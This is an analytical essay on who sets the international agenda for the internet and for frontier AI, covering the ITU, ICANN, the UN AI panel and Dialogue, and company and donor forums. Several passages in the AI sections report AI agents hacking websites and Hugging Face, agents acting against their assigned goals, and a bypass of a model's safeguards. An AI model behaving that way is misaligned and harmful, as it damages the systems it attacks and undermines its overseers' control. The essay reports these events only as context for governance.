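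The ITU led the organisation of the World Summit on the Information Society, which the United Nations held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. China and others wanted governments to take charge of the internet, while the United States wanted the private sector to lead. Delegates in Geneva could not agree and asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group. One of its members, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, later said the group had built bridges between the two sides, according to CircleID's *Multistakeholderism and Its Discontents*.

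In Tunis, governments accepted the multistakeholder model, in which governments, companies, engineers and campaigners all have a role. Some governments had wanted control of the root, but they agreed to leave ICANN in place. They asked for an Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where these groups discuss policy, including control of the root, but make no binding decisions. It first met in 2006.

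Some governments kept trying to give intergovernmental bodies more control over the internet. In 2011 participants at a meeting held by India, Brazil and South Africa proposed a UN body to oversee the internet's technical organisations, but the three countries' leaders did not fully endorse it. In December 2012 the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise its 1988 telecommunications treaty, and several governments pressed for binding rules on the internet. Most delegations signed the revised treaty, but Snyder and colleagues report that 55 states refused.

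A treaty that a large minority of governments rejects is less useful for the internet than for tobacco. Governments that joined the tobacco treaty could raise their own cigarette taxes whether or not the United States ratified it. But no government that signed the Dubai treaty could change the internet's shared root by itself, and the United States, which refused to sign, still supervised the root.

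American officials presented Dubai as a contest between authoritarian governments and a free internet, which left out a serious objection to the existing system. Just Net Coalition's *Governing the global Internet* (2014), a statement by a network of civil society groups, argued that keeping that system unchanged meant submitting to American political, economic and security interests. Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in 2013 had made this objection harder to dismiss. In October 2013 even the heads of ICANN, the IETF and other technical organisations called for ICANN and IANA to be globalised faster.

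In March 2014 the United States announced it would give up its supervision, but it ruled out any replacement led by governments or an intergovernmental organisation, which excluded the ITU. When the contract expired on 30 September 2016, supervision passed to what the Council of the European Union's *Developments on internet governance* (2016) calls the multistakeholder community, meaning the companies, engineers, users and governments that take part in ICANN. ICANN has continued without the contract but is still a Californian corporation subject to American law.

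The latest review of the Summit ended on 17 December 2025. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN forum. Its earlier mandates were temporary, and the last ran for ten years. Governments also reaffirmed the multistakeholder model and asked the Secretary-General to propose stable funding for the Forum.

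The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* calls the decision a "significant victory". It is mainly a victory for the existing division of work, because the Forum still cannot tell ICANN or the IETF what to do. The Forum's secretariat is in the UN's economic and social department, not at the ITU, which continues to help run a separate annual forum on the Summit's development goals.

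### A new venue that few people wanted

ICANN's allies have also failed to expand their role. In April 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners agreed on non-binding principles for the internet. In August the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings of business and political leaders, announced a successor called the NETmundial Initiative. Its other sponsors were ICANN and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which oversees Brazilian domain names.

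The Initiative was meant to deal with problems that no existing organisation covered. *As another group rejects proposal, is NETmundial stillborn?* (Murphy, 2014) suggests that ICANN's head, Fadi Chehadé, also wanted somewhere to send people who pressed ICANN to make policy outside its narrow remit. The sponsors planned a council of 25. They would choose 20 members from a list of nominees, keep three permanent seats for themselves, and offer one to the technical organisations and one to the Internet Governance Forum.

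The technical organisations did not want their seats on the council. The Internet Society (2014) refused to join or endorse it, arguing that no single platform could coordinate every internet issue. It also thought the sponsors were setting up the Initiative from the top down, without enough openness or accountability. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's work, refused its seat in December and called the Initiative "not needed". The Forum's organising committee was split over whether to take its seat.

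Campaigners had different objections. In *With governance of the Internet as the path being broken first*, the Just Net Coalition rejected the Initiative as a corporate-led replacement for UN governance. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who generally favour private governance of the internet, thought it would give privileged access to a small circle of insiders. Readers corrected the group on some details, pointing out that the Brazilian committee was not a state agency and that campaigners had already negotiated a say in choosing their own representatives. But both a critic of corporate power and a supporter of private governance opposed the Initiative, which suggests that the sponsors' problem went beyond ideology.

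The sponsors gave up the permanent seats on 1 December. By then only 17 people had applied to join the council, according to The Register's *ICANN and co U-turn on permanent seats for 'net 'UN Security Council'* (2014). Murphy found two ideas for discussion on the Initiative's website, one about cyberbullying and the other about connecting brains to computers.

Well-known leaders did not save the Initiative. In June 2015 the council chose five, including Chehadé and Jack Ma of the Chinese company Alibaba. At a meeting in Madrid the following February, the US official Larry Strickling asked why they should persist if nobody wanted the Initiative, according to a tweet reproduced in Domain Mondo's *NETmundial Initiative, WEF and ICANN* (2016). ITRealms' *Communiqué NETmundial Initiative* (2016), which reprints the council's statement, confirms that the sponsors' support would end on 30 June.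 The council hoped that the Brazilian committee would take over, but the Initiative lapsed that summer.

CircleID's *Moving Forward NETmundial 5 Plus Focus on Principles and Roadmap* (2016) offers a kinder explanation. It describes the Initiative as a fallback in case governments rejected the multistakeholder model, and says a UN review in December 2015 made it unnecessary. That may explain why nobody rescued the Initiative in 2016, but the most damaging refusals came a year before the review.

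The NETmundial Initiative is weak evidence about large donors, because ICANN and the World Economic Forum reportedly gave only about $200,000 each. But it shows that well-connected sponsors cannot create a rival venue if the people who run the technology see no use for it. Gavi started with a large grant and vaccines that governments wanted, whereas the Initiative mainly offered discussion and contacts, which its intended members could already find at the Internet Governance Forum.

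### What the ITU kept

The ITU still coordinates radio spectrum, and even Rutkowski treats this as an exception to its decline. Transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other across a border, and each government licenses only those on its own territory, so neighbouring governments have to agree on who uses which frequencies. Satellites create the same problem on a larger scale. An engineer who publishes a better radio standard still cannot stop a foreign broadcaster from drowning out the signal.

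The ITU also still sets telecommunications standards, including the numbering plan for international calls. For mobile networks, it sets the performance requirements for each generation, while an industry partnership writes most of the detailed specifications. Rutkowski's claim that almost everything else now happens outside the ITU is therefore too strong, though the ITU no longer leads on the standards that matter most to the internet.

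### Why ICANN's lead has lasted

ICANN has kept its position for 28 years, while the World Bank's lead over WHO lasted roughly 15. Health ministries could turn to other funders, but a government that dislikes ICANN cannot switch to another DNS root as easily. Unless most other countries switched too, its citizens would lose access to some of the domain names that everyone else uses.

The ITU's near-universal membership was also less useful than WHO's, because polio vaccinators need governments' permission, while ICANN could add a new top-level domain to the root without asking most governments. So the view that a body keeps its authority because outsiders need its members' consent holds for polio campaigns and radio frequencies, but not for domain names.

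The case partly supports the view that governments give up the agenda-setting role themselves. The United States preferred a corporation it could supervise to an organisation where it had one vote, much as it had preferred the World Bank to WHO in the 1980s. But other governments did not choose this arrangement, and many spent years trying to change it. The United States did not need their agreement because it controlled the technology.

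That control covers only part of internet policy. Governments can still regulate the companies and networks on their own territory, and democracies that support the multistakeholder model now regulate them more often. Pohle and Santaniello (2024), in *From multistakeholderism to digital sovereignty*, find that many of these democracies have adopted measures to strengthen state power over digital matters. For example, the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024) reports that an American regulator claimed authority over how networks route traffic and that the European Commission took a growing interest in regulating domain names. States also have a new UN forum on security, where they discuss how they should behave in cyberspace. It began work in March 2026, according to CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026*. None of these changes gives the ITU control of the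 root.

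## Who sets the international agenda on frontier AI

Frontier AI resembles the internet of the 1990s in that a few organisations, most of them American, control technology that other countries depend on. But today's largest AI developers are also richer than any UN agency. As of December 2026, no intergovernmental body can order them to change a model or delay its release. The United Nations has created one body to summarise AI research and another to host discussions between governments. Both work alongside forums that governments, companies and donors run themselves.

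### How states appointed the UN's panel

UN member states agreed in 2024 to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly established both by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its website that it aims to advance scientific understanding and inform international discussions with the best available evidence. It reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, with shorter briefs in between.

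More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 to three-year terms in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2 with two abstentions, so 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. According to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

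Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel. The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), records the American objection that the panel and the dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close links to the Russian state.

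Some governments tried to influence the panel's priorities at the same meeting. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computers, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The United Kingdom was more concerned with the panel's independence and asked its members to publish their working procedures.

States appoint the panel's members but do not approve its reports, so it is not an intergovernmental body in the sense that WHO is. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains the origin of this arrangement in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He writes that developing countries wanted light government guidance and more say over nominations, but richer countries opposed any channel for government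 influence.

Governments help choose the questions that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) studies, and they approve the summaries of its reports, which take six or seven years to produce. The AI panel, by contrast, can report every year, and no single government can block a finding, but governments have not had to agree to anything it publishes. The resolution that founded the AI panel did not explain how the panel should adopt its own rules.

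### Who pays for the panel

In the resolution, the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources and mandates". At a press conference in February 2026, a South African journalist reminded Guterres that the UN expected to run out of money in July and asked how it could support the panel. According to the UN transcript, Guterres named no funder but expected "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" because the subject mattered to the whole world. He also thought member states would pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules. When another journalist asked why he was confident that the United States would pay, he replied that dues were an obligation.

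The UN supplies staff from Guterres's technology office, the ITU and UNESCO, its education and science agency. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) lists the panel's named funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund of eBay's founder. The panel had not disclosed the amounts or conditions, so outsiders could not tell whether a donor covered some travel costs or paid for most of the research support.

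Money could also influence the panel through the research it reviews. Oweke notes that industry funds much AI research, which favours commercial uses over the study of social effects, and that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues also worry about the panel relying on evidence from developers. A panel that only reviews existing research cannot fill gaps that funders have left. A similar concern applies to the disease estimates that the Gates Foundation funds. Outsiders can recalculate those estimates from public data, however, whereas AI companies often keep the most informative tests of their new models in-house.

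Ahmed (2026) makes a more serious accusation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleging that the panel has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products it assesses. Such ties would be a good reason for stricter disclosure, but showing that anyone had changed a finding would require early drafts or testimony from members.

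### What the panel has said

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, including technical progress, security, the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel warned that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said there was no scientific guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, said that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits.

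These statements are blunt for a panel whose critics suspect it of being too close to the industry, but the panel cannot require anyone to act on them.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and he expects this omission to carry over into policy. The panel adapted definitions from the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, in a way that made human developers less visible. This is a plausible example of a body taking its framing from outsiders, but the omission Salvaggio dislikes most was partly the panel's own work. He also quotes a passage in which the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions.

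### What governments asked for

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Every UN member state can take part, along with companies, researchers and campaigners, but the meeting makes no binding decisions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before.

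More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions beforehand. IT-Online, a South African news site, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

The difference may be smaller than it sounds. The consultation form listed seven themes and let each respondent choose up to four, so a respondent could choose both safety and capacity-building. If 80% of governments ticked capacity-building and 75% ticked safety, capacity-building would come first even though most governments had chosen both. The Assembly's resolution had also fixed these themes before anyone replied.

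CCIA (2026), an American trade association for technology companies, ticked both themes, as well as social and economic effects and compatibility between national rules. It did not tick human rights, transparency and human oversight, or open-source software, although it suggested discussing the first two under safety. OECD (2026) offered its data on AI research, investment, jobs and incidents to help policymakers decide where to focus global efforts. If the Dialogue relies on those data, the OECD will influence the Dialogue's agenda without needing a vote.

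The Dialogue's chairs published a summary in September noting that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The second session is due in New York on 3–4 May 2027, chaired by South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new chairs also have to hold consultations at which governments agree on priority areas for international AI governance, a form of agenda-setting the UN has not yet done for AI. The results will go to a UN review in September 2027.

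### Whether the UN promotes what companies want to sell

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects that the UN has treated AI mainly as a route to economic development since 2019. He argues that the UN assumes AI will and should spread everywhere, so the remaining problem is how poorer countries can join in. To do so, they need data centres, chips, cloud services and models, and a few large companies supply most of these. A country might build a data centre through a local firm and still depend on Nvidia for chips, Amazon for cloud services and OpenAI for models.

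The panel recognized part of this problem, warning in a passage McNeil quotes that a country can obtain AI from abroad and still lose "practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". McNeil credits the panel with discussing concentrated power more directly than earlier UN documents, but thinks its proposed remedy, a global AI fund, could increase dependence if technology companies pay for it or donate computing power and training.

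The panel describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political, and promises to weigh risks and opportunities without undue optimism or pessimism. McNeil replies that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is itself political. He is right, because research can show how many clinics use AI but not whether a government should accept foreign control of the software in return for faster diagnosis.

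It is less clear that the framing came from companies. Governments favoured capacity-building more than any other group did, and China and the bloc of developing countries had pressed for it. The companies also have an interest in it. At a UN summit in November, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries. As with the United States and the Global Fund, this agreement does not show who persuaded whom. A better test would be a proposal that poorer governments want and the companies oppose, such as a right to inspect models or switch them off.

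### The Bridgetown call

Barbados and the UN hosted a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said there that AI models should be sold only on the condition that buyers can cut off access to them in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). She also agreed that a laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

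The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, explained the timing in an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. At the General Assembly in September, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches, compared with about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. This is good evidence that governments are giving AI more attention, though a country can mention AI in a speech without committing to do anything about it.

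Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, called on member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. It would cover common testing methods, transparency, reports of serious incidents and independent checks of advanced models. Gill described it as an approach that different national systems could share without uniform global rules.

The summit's final text is a political appeal. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it calls for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Guterres has proposed a fund for this with initial pledges of about $3 billion. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no donors named in the text and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

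Smaller groups of governments have gone further outside the UN process. Norway and Finland launched a call for control of frontier models, which 32 states and the European Commission had backed before the summit, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He suggested requiring companies to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. A government with a large market could enforce that alone, while the UN would need its members to act.

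### Government forums outside the UN

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) shows how hard it is to establish a new forum even with powerful founders. Canada and France wanted a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC. The United States at first refused to join, then became a founding member in 2020, partly to shape it and to form a coalition that excluded China. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat, but centres in Montreal and Paris ran the substantive work.

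Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) identifies three weaknesses in the Global Partnership on AI. Other members felt that Canada and France controlled it. Its staff changed often, and it had no stable budget because the founders had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small or voluntary. Its experts expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy belonged to governments in bodies such as the OECD.

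In July 2024 the OECD announced that the Global Partnership on AI would merge with its own AI work. The combined group had 44 member countries and drew on the OECD's regular dues. The OECD thus absorbed the newcomer rather than being displaced by it. The OECD already had a working budget and practical products, including a definition of AI and methods for tracking AI incidents.

| Forum | Founders and members | Task | Money | Main output |
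|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI, now in the OECD | Canada, France and 13 others in 2020; 44 countries after the merger | Policy analysis and non-binding standards | OECD dues and voluntary gifts | AI principles, definition and incident tracking |
| AI summits | The United Kingdom in 2023; each host invites the guests | Political declarations | Each host | Bletchley Declaration; safety commitments by 16 companies in Seoul |
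| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the European Union in 2024 | Common ways to test models | Members' own institutes | Joint testing exercises |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments in September 2026 | Talks on advanced AI and a channel for incidents | The two governments | Agreement to talk |

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. Later hosts chose other themes, with Paris holding an "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next in June 2027. Each host government clearly has much influence over the subject of its own summit but cannot bind the next host to it.

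The government institutes that test AI models have also changed their language. They launched their group in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name avoids the word "safety", which their governments disagreed about, and fits their work on comparing test methods.

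The US–China dialogue has the fewest members and potentially the most influence, because companies in those two countries build most frontier models. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks. The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead of the American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments may also take some time to agree on priorities, but if they did agree, other countries would have little chance to change those priorities.

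### Forums run by companies and donors

Companies and foundations have built a parallel set of organisations. Those in the table differ greatly in how much they can ask of a developer.

| Initiative | Founders and members | Task | Money | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Sharing safety practices | Members; a research fund of over $10 million with philanthropists | Technical reports and research grants |
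| White House Accord, September 2026 | President Trump with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company | No shared fund reported | Signed accord |
| Current AI, 2025 | France, foundations and companies including Google | AI for public purposes | $400 million at launch | Grants and open-source projects |
| Humanity AI, 2025 | Ten American foundations, including Omidyar Network | Giving the public more say over AI | $500 million over five years | Grants |

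Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The Accord may still matter more to a developer than a UN declaration, because the American government, unlike the UN, can respond to a broken promise by imposing export controls or taking away contracts.

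In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators with that access could find problems they would miss with only the finished model. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the question of who will choose them. A company that can select and dismiss its evaluators can also influence what they look for.

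Large philanthropic funders could easily pay for a UN panel. Brookings estimates that a new AI body needs $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Humanity AI plans to spend an average of $100 million a year, 14 to 20 times as much, though most of it will not go to international bodies. Omidyar already supports both the UN panel and Humanity AI. There is no public evidence that either has changed what governments discuss.

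### Company leaders inside the UN

Companies also use the UN directly. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). Outsiders can address the 15-member Council only if its members invite them, and they cannot vote. The briefing let the two men describe the dangers of AI to governments, most of which cannot test the newest models themselves.

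Sceptical experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that both companies appeared to want public favour and a chance to set the terms for their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The companies' behaviour also fits other motives. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules two weeks earlier, which would be odd if it only wanted to regulate itself, though a large company may also find strict rules easier to bear than its smaller rivals do.

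The ITU has given companies a more lasting role. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* reports that the ITU set up a commission under Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Its members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, Microsoft's president, a co-founder of Anthropic, the president of Estonia and officials from several other governments. Benioff said the commission's first meeting, in July 2026, would cover AI infrastructure, health, education, food security, disaster response, and trust and safety.

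After losing the contest over domain names, the ITU may see cooperation with companies as a way to stay relevant. The companies gain a UN platform for discussing infrastructure that some of them sell. The commission could be orchestration, if the ITU uses the companies' help to pursue goals its members have chosen, or an early form of displacement, if the companies choose the goals. A list of members and meeting topics is not enough to tell who chooses them.

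### Which decisions have had consequences

Who took particular decisions and who had to act on them is a better guide to influence than the amount of discussion at the UN, which can make the UN seem more influential than it is.

| Decision | Who took it | Who had to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether foreigners could use Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic and its users worldwide |
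| What the six companies promised in the White House Accord | The companies and the Trump administration | The companies, voluntarily |
| Which themes the Dialogue discussed | The General Assembly and the two chairs | Participants in Geneva |
| What the UN panel reported | Its 40 members | Nobody |

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic is the clearest evidence of power over frontier AI. After a report that someone could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, the department told the company to block all foreign nationals from using it, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disputed the report but shut off access worldwide. Rudaw, a Kurdish news organisation, reports that the department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and that OpenAI limited its latest model to approved partners at the government's request.

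The American government can overrule a frontier developer within its own jurisdiction, and its decisions also affect users in other countries. Its commerce secretary said it used this power to pursue American leadership in AI as well as safety. It did not need the agreement of any intergovernmental body. Between such interventions, the companies make most decisions about what to build and release. Leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

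Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". The evidence supports this for states without their own frontier developers, but the Commerce Department's order is a large exception. He also argued that the UN had the legitimacy to lead because it was the only body where the whole world was represented. The UN has had some success in widening the discussion. Many governments joined it for the first time in Geneva, and their interest in capacity-building now competes with the concern about catastrophic risk that dominated the early summits.

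The evidence that donors set the agenda is much weaker for AI than for global health. Foundations have announced large sums, but nobody has compared their grants with priorities that governments had already adopted. A researcher could do this for WHO, but governments have not yet adopted any such priorities for AI.

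## Which routes to displacement apply to AI bodies, and which rules could block them

In the earlier cases, outsiders took over parts of an agenda by five routes. They attached conditions to funding, set up rival venues, supplied the evidence, controlled the technology or, if they were powerful states, withdrew. All five routes are available in AI, but AI differs from health and the internet in three ways. Companies own the systems a body would assess and hold much of the evidence about them, the bodies are too new to have much standing, and the two leading states are rivals.

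| Route | Clearest earlier case | Compared with that case, for AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earmarked money | Polio at WHO | Cheaper for a donor, but easier to block | AI bodies cost little to run |
| Rival venue | World Bank, ICANN | Stronger | Governments have never relied on the UN for decisions about AI |
| Evidence and metrics | Disease estimates | Much stronger | Developers hold unpublished tests and records |
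| Technology | The internet's root | Weaker lock-in, but harder to govern | Several companies compete |
| Withdrawal by a major state | The United States and WHO | Less harm to the budget, more to the work | Many leading developers are American |

### Influence over a small budget

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) estimated the cost of an AI body from the budgets of 20 existing organisations.

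| Function | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Summarising the science | $5–50 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| Managing large-scale risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries | $1–10 billion |

The UN's scientific panel is among the cheaper bodies for an outside donor to fund. A donor with $10 million a year might pay for all of it, whereas the $320.9 million the Gates Foundation gave WHO in 2024 was only a minority of WHO's income. But governments could easily pay instead, since $10 million shared equally among 193 member states is about $52,000 each. They created the funding gap when they told the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources.

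A gift to the panel would pay for staff time and research support, so its influence would show up in the choice of topics. Tucker and colleagues could not tell why the panel's first report concentrated on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gave less space to the harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. They do not call this capture, and the match suggests influence by members more than by donors. But outsiders cannot rule out either explanation, because the panel has no published method for ranking topics.

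Donors' influence over AI bodies would be more like their influence in global health if they financed the $3 billion AI fund that Guterres has proposed. A body that pays for computing power and training in poorer countries needs large sums every year, and whoever supplies the money can choose which countries and projects receive it.

### Rival venues and absent states

Outsiders needed a development bank or a $750 million grant to rival WHO. In AI, a few governments or companies can start a forum cheaply, without having to win anybody away from the UN. Most decisions about frontier models do not even count as step 2 on the scale of displacement, because outsiders are moving in before any UN body has tried to make those decisions.

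The NETmundial Initiative failed partly because the people who ran the internet saw no use for it. AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House Accord themselves, so those venues start with the participants they need. Powerful states have little reason to prefer the UN. Curl asks why a country that can set standards and write export controls with a few allies would defer to an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

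The United States voted against the UN panel, so the panel began without the American support that WHO lost in 2026. Losing American cooperation matters much more than losing American money, which would do limited damage to the panel's small budget. WHO can help run a polio campaign in Pakistan without American membership, but an AI body cannot examine an unreleased model in California unless the company agrees or American law requires it.

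Rivalry makes this worse, because any decision that seems to favour the United States or China is likely to upset the other. Curl therefore argues that an AI body must not depend on its members' continued goodwill. One of his examples, a suspicion that WHO delayed declaring COVID-19 an emergency for fear of losing Chinese contributions, is weak because China has given WHO little voluntary money.

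Other states still have some power over companies that want to sell to them. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to withdraw the company's products from Europe over a draft rule on copyrighted training data. A European Union commissioner dismissed the threat, and Altman took it back. Governments with large markets could therefore enforce a condition of sale like the one Macron suggested in Bridgetown, and that condition could include outside testing.

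### Who holds the evidence and the technology

Outsiders can recheck disease estimates against public data, but only the developer decides which tests to run on an unreleased AI model and which results to publish. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, but relied on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them for many of its claims about AI's capabilities.

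The panel's first short brief, in September 2026, covered the attack on the online platform Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Counting these required records from OpenAI's systems. The panel still concluded that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling", a finding no developer would welcome. So a company that supplies evidence does not always control the findings. But this attack had hit another company and become public, and a developer that discovers a problem internally has more freedom to keep it private.

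Companies also have people on the panel, such as Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes her saying "investing in fear is not that helpful". Co-chair Maria Ressa, who does not work for such a company, also criticised extreme language at the same event, so Barral's remark is poor evidence of company influence. Barral still has a conflict of interest, because the panel assesses technology that her employer sells.

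A single AI company's lead is less secure than ICANN's control of the internet's root, because a government can switch to another company's model without cutting its citizens off from everyone else. For the same reason, an international body has no single place from which to govern AI. Advanced chips are more like the root, since few countries can make them or the machines that produce them. Curl names the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which he expects to resist sharing control, but leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the chips.

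### Should philanthropists start the institution?

Some people think private money should move first because governments are slow. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) asked one or more philanthropists to give tens of millions of dollars for a new body with 50 to 60 full-time experts. It would help any government drafting AI laws, bring competing standards organisations together and support research in the public interest. The UN could take it over within three years.

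Harris and Deb's main precedent is the $1 billion that Ted Turner, the American media owner, pledged to UN causes in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. The money went through a separate UN Foundation, but the UN kept a say over its use through an office whose advisory board the Deputy Secretary-General chairs. Harris and Deb also note that foundations helped pay for the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. That body later recommended the scientific panel, so donors have already helped governments create a panel that might have taken longer without them.

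The proposal's founders would choose the first staff and priorities before any government had a vote. One suggested task is to draft a worldwide licensing standard for AI systems, ready for countries to adopt. When the UN took over, it would inherit both a description of the problem and a remedy from private donors, so the institution would be at step 3 on the scale of displacement from its first day. Harris and Deb admit that philanthropic wealth is "never apolitical" and want checks on the funders, but say little about what the checks should be.

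Deb also had a conflict of interest in recommending a larger role for foundations. Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network, which makes grants in this field and has since become a funder of the UN panel. The paper discloses the post, and the conflict does not refute its argument.

Donors may also leave. If the gift were $30 million over three years, it would provide $10 million a year, or roughly $180,000 for each of 55 experts, including travel and offices. That is little for people whom AI companies also want to hire, and the money would run out after three years whether or not the UN was ready. Governments backed the Global Partnership on AI, and it still suffered from staff turnover and an unstable budget.

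Harris and Deb wrote that no intergovernmental body had a role in AI governance, which is no longer true. Their argument for speed holds up better. The UN panel only reviews research and the Dialogue only hosts discussion, so a health or justice ministry that wants help with a draft AI law still has no obvious international office to ask. A donor could fund that help with less risk of displacement if governments chose the tasks first.

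### Should companies choose a private regulator?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a scheme for the United States that would give private organisations more lasting authority.

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private regulators that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these regulators, which checks its safety and security every year.
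3. In return, people cannot sue a certified developer for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. If a regulator neglects its job, the commission can revoke its licence. Every developer it certified then loses protection from lawsuits.

Ball thinks that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that competing regulators could discover better methods. He sees no present path to worldwide governance, because countries distrust one another and would not accept the surveillance it might need. He argues that private regulators cross borders more easily than governments, so a scheme that worked in the United States could spread.

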